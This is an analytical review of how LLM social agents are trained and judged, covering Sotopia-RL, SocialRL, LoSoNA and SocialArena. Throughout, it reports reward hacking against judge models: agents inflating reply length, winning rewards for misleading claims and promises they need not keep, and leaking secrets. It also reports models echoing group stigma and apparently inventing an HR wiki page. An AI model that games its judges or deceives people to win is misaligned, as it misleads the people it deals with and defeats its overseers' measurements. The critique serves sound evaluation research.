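Sotopia-π treats every turn in a selected conversation as a good example, including the turns that did nothing or nearly lost the deal. *Sotopia-RL* tries to work out which utterances earned the result. GPT-4o reads the finished conversation and rates how much each of the agent's utterances contributed. The reward for an utterance is

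r = G × A

where G is the goal score for the whole episode, from 0 to 10, and A is the utterance's share of credit, from 0 to 1. If the agent scored 8 for its goal and an utterance has a credit of 0.75, its reward is 6. An equally important utterance in a conversation that scored 2 gets 1.5. The values of A don't have to add up to 1, so several utterances in the same conversation can all get high credit.

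This formula has no term for honesty. The researchers point out that a misleading claim can help an agent get a better deal, and the formula rewards such a claim like any other useful utterance. The car seller who lied about the crash would have reached the goal (G = 10) largely through the lie, so with A = 1 the lie would get the highest possible reward.

The researchers calculate the same kind of reward for the relationship and for knowledge gained. They rescale each to run from 0 to 1 and average the three:

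r = (r for goal + r for relationship + r for knowledge) / 3

An utterance with rescaled rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 gets 0.6. The lowest and highest values used for rescaling have to come from many conversations. G multiplies every utterance in a conversation equally, so rescaling within a single conversation would cancel it out, and a failed episode would be worth as much as a successful one.

During training, the outcome of a conversation is not yet known, so the researchers trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these rewards from the conversation so far. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, first imitated conversations between copies of GPT-4o. It then wrote 16 candidate replies at each point in a conversation, and training made it more likely to produce the replies that the reward model scored above the group's average.

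The new agent did much better when GPT-4o could see how the conversation continued before assigning credit to each utterance. With GPT-4o as the final judge and an imitation-trained agent as the partner, it scored 7.81 for goals on the hard tasks. When GPT-4o assigned credit without seeing the rest of the conversation, the score was 6.69, slightly below the 6.76 from imitation alone. Giving every utterance the full goal score produced the lowest result, 5.61.

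Four people also labeled the utterances in 20 conversations. Their labels correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.93, and GPT-4o's correlated with theirs at 0.64 to 0.77. The credit GPT-4o assigned is therefore reasonable on the whole, though it generally agreed with people less than they agreed with one another.

Rewarding only the relationship produced a goal score of 7.24, about the same as the 7.21 from rewarding only the goal. The researchers conclude that the dimensions are related, which is plausible, since friendly negotiators often get what they want. The scores would also be similar if GPT-4o's ratings on different dimensions responded to the same superficial features. These figures can't distinguish the two explanations, because GPT-4o supplied both the rewards and the final scores.

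With GPT-4o as the partner, the agent's main results are 7.17 on the hard tasks and 8.31 on the full set, compared with 6.97 and 8.19 for GPT-4o itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on the full set, at 8.42. The researchers argue that an agent that merely copied GPT-4o could not have overtaken it. But GPT-4o is also the judge, so an agent can overtake it either by becoming more skillful or by fitting its scoring more closely. The lead on the hard tasks is also small. The trained agent scored 7.39 in another test with the same partner and judge, so repeated measurements differ by about as much as the lead.

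### Five judges, five partners and four human raters

*Sotopia-RL* states that its gains do not come from reward hacking. The main evidence is that the gains persist with a different judge or partner. The table shows five judges' goal scores on the hard tasks, with an imitation-trained agent as the partner.

| Judge | Imitation only | Sotopia-RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (also used in training) | 6.76 | 7.81 | 1.05 |
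| GPT-4 | 6.76 | 8.25 | 1.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.06 | 7.35 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.83 | 7.75 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.19 | 8.05 | 0.86 |

This is good evidence that the agent did not learn only GPT-4o's peculiarities. If it had, the gain would have been much smaller under the other four judges, but under two of them it was larger than under GPT-4o. The result is weak evidence against errors that the judges share, such as overrating the same habit.

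Length may be one such habit. The agent averaged 77 words per utterance, compared with 37 after imitation alone, and its conversations lasted 19.6 turns instead of 14.4. The researchers present this as a sign of richer conversation. People who played Sotopia's hard tasks in 2023 used about 17 words a turn. Longer conversations also ranked higher in the medical role-plays described earlier, though that may have been partly because their content was better.

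Changing the partner tests whether the agent has learned tricks that work only on the kind of model it practiced with. The agent beat imitation with all five partners, but its gain varied widely. It was 1.48 points with GPT-4o, 0.38 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Claude, its overall score across the seven dimensions fell slightly, from 3.35 to 3.24. GPT-4o judged all of these conversations, so this test doesn't help rule out errors in the judge.

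The researchers collected human ratings, which are the best evidence on the question. Four colleagues first agreed on how to score five sample conversations. They then rated goal completion in 28 hard-task conversations per agent, without knowing which method had trained each agent.

| Agent | Scored by GPT-4o | Scored by people | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 0.674 |
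| Sotopia-RL, goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 0.754 |
| Sotopia-RL, all three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 | 0.866 |

People ranked the three agents in the same order as GPT-4o, which supports the claim of real progress, but their scores showed about half as much improvement. The full agent scored higher than the Sotopia-π method by 0.97 points when GPT-4o judged and 0.48 when people did. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised GPT-4o's scores by 0.60 points but people's by only 0.09, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 28 conversations.

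GPT-4o overrated the full agent by 1.92 points and the other two by about 1.4. But its scores correlated best with people's for the full agent, so in this experiment the judge ranked that agent's conversations more accurately while inflating their average more. Part of the difference may come from sampling, because the GPT-4o figures match its averages for the whole hard set of 140 conversations. The result still resembles the one from Sotopia-π, where the gain in human ratings was 57% of the gain in the judge's. These data fit a real improvement of about half the reported size, so the claim that there was no reward hacking is too strong.

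The human raters scored only goals, so they did not check a possible problem with secrets. On the full set of tasks, the secrets score fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61 with all three rewards. Agents rewarded only for the relationship or only for knowledge both scored −0.03, so the combination seems to matter. Doubling the weight of one of the three rewards lowered the secrets score further, to between −0.74 and −1.31. If GPT-4o is as lenient about leaked secrets as GPT-4 was, the true decline is larger. The overall score still rose from 3.55 to 3.94 because gains in other scores outweighed the decline.

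### SocialRL's retest with other partners

*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Sotopia-RL as a baseline for its own method and tested both with four partners. The judge was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which the original Sotopia-RL did not use. The table gives goal scores on the hard tasks for agents based on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Partner | Untrained | Sotopia-RL, rebuilt | SocialRL |
|---|---|---|---|
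| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.38 | 6.92 | 6.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.03 | 4.68 | 6.06 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.58 | 4.43 | 6.03 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.18 | 4.34 | 5.54 |

The rebuilt Sotopia-RL agent gained 1.54 points when its partner was the model it had been built from. It gained 0.16 with GPT-5.5 as its partner and lost 0.15 with Qwen3.5-35B. The last two changes are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. An agent that had learned to negotiate well in general should have kept more of its advantage with these partners, so the results suggest that it had partly learned what works on a model like itself.

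On 259 held-out tasks from the Sotopia-π collection, however, the method's success rate with GPT-5.5 as the partner rose from 52.5% to 60.5%, the largest gain with any of the four partners. The loss of the advantage therefore seems confined to tasks where the two characters' goals conflict sharply. The decline in relationships was more widespread. With Qwen3.5-35B as the partner, the relationship score on the held-out tasks fell from 0.321 to 0.178 on a scale from −1 to 1, even though the method rewards good relationships.

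The retest deserves some caution because the inventors of a rival method ran it using their own trained version of Sotopia-RL, and a poorer copy would show smaller gains. However, the original study's smallest gains also came with strong partners from other model families, which is consistent with the retest.

Wang and colleagues reward whole conversations. After each of the agent's turns, a judge model writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six qualities, such as progress toward the goal, attention to the other person's feelings and consistency with the character. The score for a quality is the share of its criteria that the turn passes. A weighted average of the six gives the *process reward*, with more weight on rapport early in the conversation and on the goal in the middle. At the last turn, the agent also gets a reward for the outcome:

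reward for a turn = 0.3 × process reward (+ outcome reward, at the last turn)

A turn with a process reward of 0.7 receives 0.21, or 1.21 if it ends the conversation and the outcome reward is 1. Over ten turns, process rewards of this size add up to 2.1 before any discount for delay, so the judge's opinion of single turns can add more to the total than the outcome does.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B supplied the process rewards but did not do the final scoring. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the only judge named for outcomes, which suggests that it both rewarded outcomes in training and scored them in the tests. If so, the final scores are only partly independent of the training.

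Three people rated 100 of the conversations. Their average ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.930 for goals and 0.946 for relationships, far higher than in the earlier studies. The goal score here is a strict yes or no that requires a quotation from the conversation as evidence, which is easier to agree on than a mark out of 10. But these correlations don't show how the average human scores of trained and untrained agents differ, and that comparison revealed the inflation in Sotopia-π and Sotopia-RL.

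SocialRL's gains also depended on the partner. It raised goal achievement by an average of 9.2 percentage points across four base models and four sets of tasks. But on the hard tasks with GPT-5.5 as the partner, training lowered the goal scores of two of the four base models, Qwen3-8B from 6.58 to 5.94 and Gemma-3-4B from 7.05 to 6.22.

### Rewards for planning a reply

*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* starts from the concern that agents trained on goal scores may learn shortcut phrases instead of how to understand people. Its agent first thinks about the situation and writes a short strategy, then writes a reply meant to follow it.

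Judge models provide most of the rewards. One estimates the agent's progress toward its goal, from 0 to 10, before and after each reply, and the reward depends on the share of the remaining points that the reply gained. If the estimate rises from 6 to 8, the reply has gained 2 of the 4 remaining points, or 0.5. The formula rescales this value from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1, so the reward is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. A reply that leaves the estimate unchanged gets 0.5. Another judge rates how closely the reply follows the strategy, and a simple word count reduces the reward if the agent repeats its own previous turn.

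The method also accounts for the judge's inconsistency. A judge can give different scores to almost identical conversations, so small differences between candidate replies may be noise. The agent writes several replies and receives the goal reward only if their scores vary by more than a set threshold. Otherwise, it receives the reward for following the strategy. This should protect the agent from learning random errors, but not from learning the judge's biases. If the judge consistently favors one style of reply, the scores will differ by more than the threshold even if that style is no better.

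The researchers report that their trained Qwen2.5-7B agent beat GPT-4o by 7.32% on average goal completion, with GPT-4o as the partner. People may notice less of an advantage if the final judge shares errors with the judges that supplied the rewards. In the two studies that compared average human and judge scores, the gain in human scores was only about half the gain in the judge's scores. A reduction of that size would leave only a small advantage here.

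### One model in every role, with GPT-5 as the judge

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, had a single model play every participant in a conversation and learn from all of them at once. In the Sotopia experiments, GPT-5 scored each participant on the seven dimensions at the end of the conversation, and the combined score was the reward. GPT-5-Chat did the scoring in the final evaluation. The two judges are different models, but they come from the same company and generation and probably share many errors.

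The researchers had their trained agent and a Sotopia-RL agent each hold 100 conversations with the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. The judge, GPT-5-Chat, gave the researchers' agent moderately higher scores on the dimensions their agent was trained on. This comparison favors their agent because it had learned from a model closely related to GPT-5-Chat, while the Sotopia-RL agent had learned from GPT-4o's ratings.

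The new agent's lead was larger on five measures that were not part of the reward, including empathy, persuasion and willingness to compromise. This is some evidence that it learned more than how to satisfy one rubric. But the same judge also scored these measures, so the result can't show that people would agree.

A judge can overrate conduct in a simulation when it scores strategic commitment, one of the five measures. This measure credits an agent for using promises to win cooperation now. In one example, a character who wants fried chicken tonight promises a health-conscious friend that they will go to a salad bar tomorrow. Between real friends this can be a fair compromise, because the friend will remember the promise. In a simulation that ends after one conversation, the character gets the chicken and never has to keep the promise. A judge that assumes the promise is sincere will reward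 an agent for making promises whether or not it would keep them.

Jiang and colleagues discuss reward hacking more openly than most. When a whole conversation gets one score at the end, a poor turn is rewarded if the conversation happens to finish well. Their small models often repeated instructions or mixed languages, and the final reward could reinforce such turns. To prevent this, they started training from good examples, had GPT-5 check every turn, withheld the reward from turns that failed, and stopped training when too many did. They report that training easily failed without these measures. The turn check used the same model that scored the conversations, and it can catch only the faults that GPT-5 recognizes.

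The problem persisted when the reward did not depend on a judge. The researchers also trained agents on Werewolf, a party game in which a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and the rest try to vote them out. The reward was based on the game's outcome, with 1 for the winning side and 0 for the losing side, reduced for players eliminated early. The hostile team's win rate rose from about 55% to 72%, and its surviving players were often good at hiding their identity and misdirecting votes, which is part of the game. But one side always wins, however badly everyone plays, so careless turns on the winning side were also rewarded.

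## LoSoNA and judging whether a reply fits a group's unstated norm

Sotopia's judge has to work out the social rules of a situation, and it does so poorly. LoSoNA, which Winiarek and colleagues released in June 2026, gives its judge the much narrower task of deciding, yes or no, whether one chat message follows one norm that the group has shown but never stated. The judge is given the norm in writing, whereas the agent has to infer it from the chat.

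All three researchers work at Humalike, a company that sells social skills for AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models lack these skills. They have published the scenarios, so others can rerun the test.

### A group that answers bad news with questions

One scenario is set in the group chat of a macroeconomics master's course, just after the exam results come out. Toby reports failing with 48, and Farah asks whether the problem was the dynamic programming section or the essay. Later Farah finds a 42 on the first paper, and Elena asks about a possible error in the discount factor. She then writes that the 72 on the portal was a mistake and the real mark is 45. The agent, playing a student called Jian, writes the next message.

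The hidden norm is to answer bad news with practical or diagnostic questions, without sympathy or reassurance. Qwen2.5-72B replied, "That's rough, Elena. Looks like there was a glitch." It failed because "That's rough" is sympathy. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked whether the breakdown had changed too or only the overall score, and passed. The pass is debatable because Gemini also wrote that the drop had to be a glitch, which Elena could take as reassurance.

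Qwen's reply would be polite in most groups, which is probably why it failed here. Models seem to use the same manners in every group. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), an earlier benchmark from the same team, tested six models on pairs of opposite norms. The models complied 99.3% of the time when the group used informal address, but only 64.3% when it used formal address.

In the published part of the exam scenario's chat, members ask questions after bad news, but nobody offers sympathy and gets a cold response. A newcomer could reasonably conclude that questions are welcome without concluding that sympathy is unwelcome. A reply such as "Ouch, which paper brought it down?" might suit this group well, yet it would fail.

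### How the researchers chose 38 scenarios

Winiarek and colleagues paired 17 kinds of event, such as bug reports and shared bills, with 22 norms and dropped the implausible pairs, leaving 353. The norms include answering yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no", deflecting praise, and naming a risk before agreeing to a plan. Each synthetic chat has 20 to 34 messages. Two or three messages demonstrate the norm, and most of the rest are ordinary talk. The last message invites a reply that will show whether the agent has picked up the norm.

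The researchers next removed candidates that a default assistant could pass without learning anything from the group. They had Gemini 3 Pro Preview answer the final message of each chat with the demonstrations removed, and dropped the candidate if the answer complied with the norm. They then read the remaining chats themselves and accepted 38. Sixteen norms appear in two scenarios and six in only one, so the results provide little evidence about any particular norm.

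This screening makes a pass more informative, but it also lowers scores. An agent that fails 60% of these scenarios would not fail 60% of the time in real group chats, where everyday politeness is often what people want. The screening may also affect Gemini agents differently from the others, because removing scenarios that one Gemini model passed by default may have lowered the starting scores of other Gemini models and left them more room to improve.

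### What the judge reads and decides

The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reads the norm, the chat, the final message and the agent's reply. It also gets an example of a reply that follows the norm and one that breaks it. Its six-step instructions have it identify what kind of reply the final message invites, work out what the norm requires there, and check whether the agent's reply does it. It may fail a reply only for breaking the norm or leaving out something the norm requires. Awkward or incomplete replies still pass. Extra material doesn't matter unless the norm bans it, as with "That's rough".

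There is a good case for such narrow questions. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a toolkit for this kind of scoring, argues that yes-or-no criteria avoid the subjectivity of rating scales. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, agreement between judges and people was about 20 percentage points higher with two possible grades than with three. Part of that gain is automatic, since raters with fewer options have fewer ways to disagree.

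The narrow question doesn't cover whether the reply is true or useful. In another scenario, colleagues answer basic questions by pointing to a document. When one of them asked which category to use for an education stipend, Gemini replied that the HR wiki covers it under the expense reimbursement guidelines, and the reply passed. The published part of the chat doesn't mention such a page, so Gemini may have invented it, and the judge isn't instructed to check.

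Each agent answers every scenario three times, and the scenario counts as a pass if

y₁ + y₂ + y₃ ≥ 2

where y is 1 for a reply that the judge passes and 0 for one that it fails. An agent's score is the percentage of the 38 scenarios it passes. The vote reduces the effect of a single lucky or unlucky reply, but not of a consistent error by the judge.

### Results with and without a hint

The researchers tested eight models with several prompts. In the plain prompt, they only asked for the next chat message. In another, they hinted that the conversation might contain a repeated local pattern or norm, without naming it. The table gives scores with 95% intervals in brackets.

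| Agent | No hint | With the hint | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% (21.1 to 52.6) | 84.2% (71.1 to 94.7) | +47.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% (31.6 to 63.2) | 81.6% (68.4 to 92.1) | +34.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% (21.1 to 52.6) | 47.4% (31.6 to 63.2) | +10.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1% (7.9 to 34.2) | 31.6% (18.4 to 47.4) | +10.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% (15.8 to 44.7) | 36.8% (21.1 to 52.6) | +7.9 |
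| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% (18.4 to 50.0) | 36.8% (21.1 to 52.6) | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7% (10.5 to 36.8) | 23.7% (10.5 to 36.8) | 0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% (21.1 to 52.6) | 26.3% (13.2 to 42.1) | −10.5 |

Without the hint, seven of the eight models scored below 37%. With only 38 scenarios, each worth 2.6 points, the intervals are too wide to rank most of the models, but Gemini's gain is clearly real, with an interval of 31.6 to 63.2 points. The six models other than Gemini and Fable 5 gained an average of only 3.5 points.

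Unlike the unhinted prompt, the hinted one also told the agent to reply only to the latest message. A third prompt gave that instruction and asked the agent to consider the group's tone and habits, but didn't mention norms. Gemini scored 47.4% with this prompt and Fable 5 scored 44.7%. With the hinted prompt, each passed 14 more scenarios, a gain of about 37 percentage points, so mentioning a norm still accounts for most of the improvement.

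During development, the researchers also tried explicitly telling agents to find similar earlier messages and copy the pattern, which could bring scores close to the maximum. The chats evidently contain enough information, but agents struggle to recognize, without being told, that the earlier messages should shape their reply.

I would put little weight on the smaller changes.

The paper also counts the scenarios that each model gained and lost with the hint, and for most models these counts don't match the main results. For Qwen they imply a net loss of five scenarios, but the main results show no change. Gemini's counts match exactly.

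Even a large gain may come more from imitation than from understanding. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer among agents who shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden, arbitrary norm. Newcomers copied individual members' quirks along with the norm, even when this used up their limited word count. LoSoNA's judge ignores harmless extras, so an agent that copied everything could still pass.

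### The audit of the Gemini judge

Gemini 3.1 Pro was both the judge and the highest-scoring agent, which raises the possibility of self-preference. Winiarek and colleagues therefore checked a random sample of 100 verdicts by hand. The auditor agreed with 85 of them. Of the other 15, three were false passes and 12 were false failures. In total, the judge passed 29 replies and the auditor passed 38.

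| | Auditor passed | Auditor failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 26 | 3 | 29 |
| Judge failed | 12 | 59 | 71 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The agreement expected by chance is (0.29 × 0.38) + (0.71 × 0.62) = 0.55, which gives

κ = (0.85 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.67

*SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specifications, also uses yes-or-no criteria and allows a rough comparison. Two human reviewers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.75, and a single judge verdict agreed with a reviewer at an average of 0.74. LoSoNA's judge does somewhat worse, but its audit has only one set of human labels, so we can't tell how much people would agree on these norms.

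A judge's agreement with humans also depends on which humans do the rating. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with the scores experts and crowdworkers gave the same summaries. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with crowdworkers. The team that wrote the LoSoNA norms also did the audit, and members of a real student chat might judge the replies differently.

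The judge was too strict. It failed 12 of the 38 replies that the auditor passed (32%), but passed only three of the 62 that the auditor failed (5%). If both kinds of error were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. One plausible reason for the strictness is that LoSoNA's instructions make any trace of a banned feature a failure, while a person may overlook two words of sympathy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) also found that language-model judges gave lower scores than human raters on six of seven sets of ratings. Sotopia's judge, however, was too lenient on social rules.

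Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a standard correction for such errors:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge passes, here 26/38 or 0.684. Specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails, here 59/62 or 0.952. For the audited sample, the formula corrects the judge's pass rate of 29% to the auditor's 38%.

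The correction gives impossible results for the best agents. With the hint, the judge passed 84.2% of Gemini's individual replies and 80.7% of Fable 5's, which the formula converts to 125% and 119%. These exceed 100% because, at the audit's error rates, the judge would pass only 68% of even a perfect agent's replies. Chance may explain part of this, since an audit with 38 good replies is consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from about 53% to 81%. But the judge probably also passes good replies from these two hinted agents more often than good replies in general. Both agents may follow the norm more conspicuously once they know to look for one.

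*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying the same correction to every model can reverse their ranking when the judge's errors differ between models. LoSoNA has 32 combinations of model and prompt, so a random audit of 100 replies would include about three replies from each combination, far too few to measure the judge's errors separately for each one.

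### Rescoring with Claude Opus 4.8

As a second check, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore the replies. They report the same overall pattern and high agreement with Gemini's verdicts, though they give no figure for the agreement. Gemini's large gain is therefore unlikely to come only from a Gemini judge favoring Gemini text, especially since Fable 5 also gained a lot under the Gemini judge.

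Rescoring with Opus doesn't explain Gemini's strictness, because the researchers don't report how Opus scored the 12 replies that Gemini wrongly failed. Both judges used the same written norms, so a norm that describes the group badly would skew both sets of scores. The judges may also share other errors. Among leading models judging pairs of answers, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average error correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. Opus was also one of the agents tested, and it comes from the same company as Fable 5. In a stronger check, several people who don't know which model wrote each reply would label replies from every model, with and without the hint.

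### When the group's norm is harmful

Even a perfect judge would measure only whether the reply fits the norm. Some of LoSoNA's norms are harmless matters of style, but others have drawbacks. Under one, members don't apologize when somebody points out an obvious mistake, and under another, they give assessments without hedging. An agent that isn't sure whether a server is safe to restart would meet the no-hedging norm by sounding certain.

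In two scenarios the norm is to defend a member under attack. In a running group's chat, Marco mocks other members' pace and the rest tell him to stop. When he turns on Chloe, an agent that stands up for her passes. If the rest had joined in the mockery, the same scoring method would pass an agent for joining in too.

There are good reasons to want agents that adapt to local norms, since many of these norms hurt nobody, and an agent that keeps consoling people who want practical questions imposes its own manners on them. But the existence of a norm is weak evidence that it is good, even for the group that keeps it. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017), people played a game in which paying into a common fund lost money for both the payer and the group. Players paid in more when they could punish one another, and most people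 considered it socially inappropriate not to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* adds that many norms persist despite being widely unpopular, so an agent that copies what members do may adopt a custom that most of them dislike.

Models already go along with harmful groups. *SDARE-Bench* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight mostly open-weight models conversations that ended with a request for advice or wording. The conversations often contained stigma, such as treating somebody with an illness as dangerous. In group chats, the models expressed stigma in 69% of replies and pushed back in 4.8%. With single users, they expressed stigma in 31% of replies and pushed back in 14.6%. The two sets of conversations also differed in length and structure, so group size alone may not explain the gap. Among group chats that contained stigma, the rate of replies expressing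 stigma rose from 79.9% to 97.5% when three speakers backed the person expressing it and nobody objected.

Many of those replies could pass a test that scored only fit. A second yes-or-no question, about whether the reply deceives or harms anyone, would distinguish fitting in from acting well. An agent could then fail the question about fit for a good reason, such as refusing to join in mocking Chloe.

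Winiarek and colleagues acknowledge the danger of adapting to harmful norms and warn that agents that fit in well are easier to mistake for people. *Humanlike Multi-user Agent (HUMA)* (2025) describes a controlled study in which participants had difficulty identifying an AI group-chat facilitator as nonhuman. Winiarek and colleagues call for disclosure because a group that doesn't know one of its members is an AI can't decide whether it wants that member to follow its norms.

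## SocialArena and human votes compared with judge models

SocialArena bases its whole ranking on human votes, whereas LoSoNA's only human labels are 100 verdicts from its own team. Wang and colleagues, mostly researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, hired and trained annotators to choose between role-played replies from 15 language models. The annotators cast 17,676 votes across 5,702 invented situations. The researchers then tested whether judge models could have done the same work.

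### How annotators compare two replies

In one published situation, former colleagues Alex and Jamie meet in a café. Alex's company has just raised money, while Jamie faces a reorganization at the old firm and has worked three weekends in a row. The conversation stops after Jamie mentions answering emails at 2 a.m., and two models each write Alex's next reply. An annotator who doesn't know which models wrote the replies compares them and chooses one of four labels: A is better, B is better, both are good, or both are poor. An earlier project, *PARIKSHA* (2024), used a single label for all ties, so its labels didn't show whether two tied answers were both good or both bad.

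Each model must also write its character's thoughts before replying, including what the other person may feel, want or believe. Annotators compare these thoughts under as many as seven headings, then compare the thinking as a whole and the final behavior. Wang and colleagues do not explain how these verdicts produce the single winner that enters the ranking.

At least three annotators label each pair of replies, and the majority decides. If all three choose different labels, the researchers discard the comparison. Annotators must give written reasons that point to something in the replies, so "clearer" or "more thorough" alone is not enough.

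The annotators follow shared rules rather than personal preference. They generally prefer the more empathetic or persuasive reply. However, a reply should not win if it settles the immediate dispute with a compromise that makes the character look weak in the long run, sympathizes with somebody who has cheated or stolen, or has a traumatized character recover in a sentence. Expert reviewers check a sample of each annotator's work, and the researchers remove the annotator's whole batch if less than 75% of the sample passes. Like Sotopia's qualifying test, this check brings the labels closer to the researchers' own views.

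### From votes to an Elo rating

Elo, a rating system from chess, turns the results into one number per model. Before a comparison, the formula predicts model A's score from the two current ratings:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The result then changes A's rating:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 if A wins, 0 if it loses and, in most versions, 0.5 if it draws. K limits how far one result can move a rating. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares speech models, sets K at 4, and *SlopBench* (2026), where visitors pick the sloppier of two texts, sets it at 32. Wang and colleagues do not give their value of K.

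Suppose A has 1,100 points, B has 1,000 and K is 32. The formula gives A an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64. If A wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.64) = 11.5 points and B loses 11.5. If B wins, A loses 20.5 points, because the result was less expected. If they draw, A loses 4.5 points.

*SlopBench* counts every tie as a draw. If SocialArena does the same, a tie between two excellent replies has the same effect on the ratings as a tie between two terrible ones, so the ranking loses the information the fourth label was meant to add.

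*am-ELO* (2025) points out that the order of the votes can also affect the ratings. Suppose two models start at 1,000 with K set to 32, and each beats the other once. The model that won first ends about three points behind, because it had the higher rating when it lost and so lost more points than it had gained. Researchers can avoid this by fitting the ratings to all the votes at once. *am-ELO* also objects that ordinary Elo treats all annotators as equally able, although SocialArena's quality checks should reduce that problem.

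GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao-Seed-1.8 took the top three places with similar ratings, and small models came last. A Qwen model wrote the scenarios, which could have favored other Qwen models. However, the newer Qwen3.5-397B ranked well below Qwen3-Max, although the two do about equally well on technical benchmarks. Each pair of models was compared 50 to 80 times. One of two equally good models would win at least 30 of 50 decisive comparisons about one time in five, so the direct results between two models are weak evidence. The overall ratings are steadier because each model had at least 700 comparisons.

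### What the annotators praised and criticized

Wang and colleagues used a language model to extract 51,203 judgments from the annotators' written reasons and grouped them into 100 themes. Annotators often wrote about whether a reply would build or repair a relationship, calm a conflict or settle something. They seemed to care more about a reply's effect on the people involved than about whether it was correct in isolation. Criticism outnumbered praise on nearly all the common themes, but remarks about staying in character were more evenly divided.

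The researchers conclude that models understand social situations better than they act in them, partly because six of the ten most common themes concern behavior. But 60 of the 100 themes concern behavior, so a random selection of ten would include about six on average. Comments on how well the models understood other people were also overwhelmingly negative. The annotators' instructions also complicate the comparison, since a correct insight counts in a model's favor only if it leads to a better reply.

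The conclusion may still be right, because two models in LoSoNA followed unstated norms far more often after a hint that such a norm might exist. SocialArena would give stronger evidence if annotators rated understanding and behavior separately on a common scale.

Some of the criticism may also result from the format. The models had to reply in one to three sentences, which is rarely enough to repair a friendship or finish a negotiation. But the short format also helped keep annotators from simply rewarding length. The longer reply won in only 51% of comparisons.

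### Rankings by type of scenario

The models' ranking changed with the type of scenario. Wang and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders. They also randomly split the data for each scenario type in half to check whether its ranking was stable.

The two halves agreed well for conflict, friendship, family, romance, strangers, fantasy role-play, and superiors and subordinates, but the rankings for different types did not agree well with each other. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all of the differences between the rankings. The rankings for workplaces, neighbors and business were close to the one for conflict, probably because many of those scenarios involve conflict.

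An overall rating therefore depends on the mix of scenarios. Suppose one model wins 60% of its comparisons in conflicts and 40% in romances, while another does the reverse. If two-thirds of the scenarios are conflicts, the first model wins 53% overall and the second 47%. If two-thirds are romances, the second model wins 53% and the first 47%.

SocialArena's mix of situations also differs from that of ordinary life. It samples its categories evenly instead of by how often such situations occur, and it excludes serious illness, affairs and major betrayals, as well as trivial matters such as where colleagues should order lunch. A single score for social competence is useful only to someone who faces roughly the same mix of situations, so a company choosing a model for a companionship app would learn more from the friendship and romance rankings than from the overall one.

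### Four judge models on 152 comparisons

To test judge models, three experts labeled and cross-checked a random sample of comparisons, producing a set of 152. A randomly chosen annotator and four models then judged each comparison independently. The researchers compared these labels and written reasons with the experts'.

| Judge | Same label as the experts | Similar reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One human annotator | 83.6% | 76.3% |
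| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.7% | 15.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 42.8% | 25.0% |

The best and worst models differ by only three comparisons, so this test can't rank them. All four did far worse than the human annotators.

For the four models' 44% agreement with the experts, 25% is too low a baseline, because it assumes guessing among four equally common labels, and the labels were not equally common. Across SocialArena, 43.6% of votes were for B, 39.2% were for A, and the remaining 17.1% were for the two kinds of tie. If the 152 comparisons had a similar mix, a judge that always answered B would match the experts about 44% of the time, as often as the models did. A judge that guessed at random, but used each label as often as the annotators did, would be right about 36% of the time.

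The human annotators' 84% agreement with expert labels may also be higher than usual. In the main data, all three annotators agreed on 39.2% of comparisons, exactly two agreed on 52.5%, and all three differed on 8.3%. When exactly two agree, only one of the three possible pairs matches, so two randomly chosen annotators agreed about 0.392 + 0.525 / 3 = 57% of the time. With 36% agreement expected by chance, kappa is about 0.3. Annotators who agree with one another this seldom would not normally match expert labels so often, so the experts' cross-checking may have left clearer cases than usual.

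### Why other studies report closer agreement

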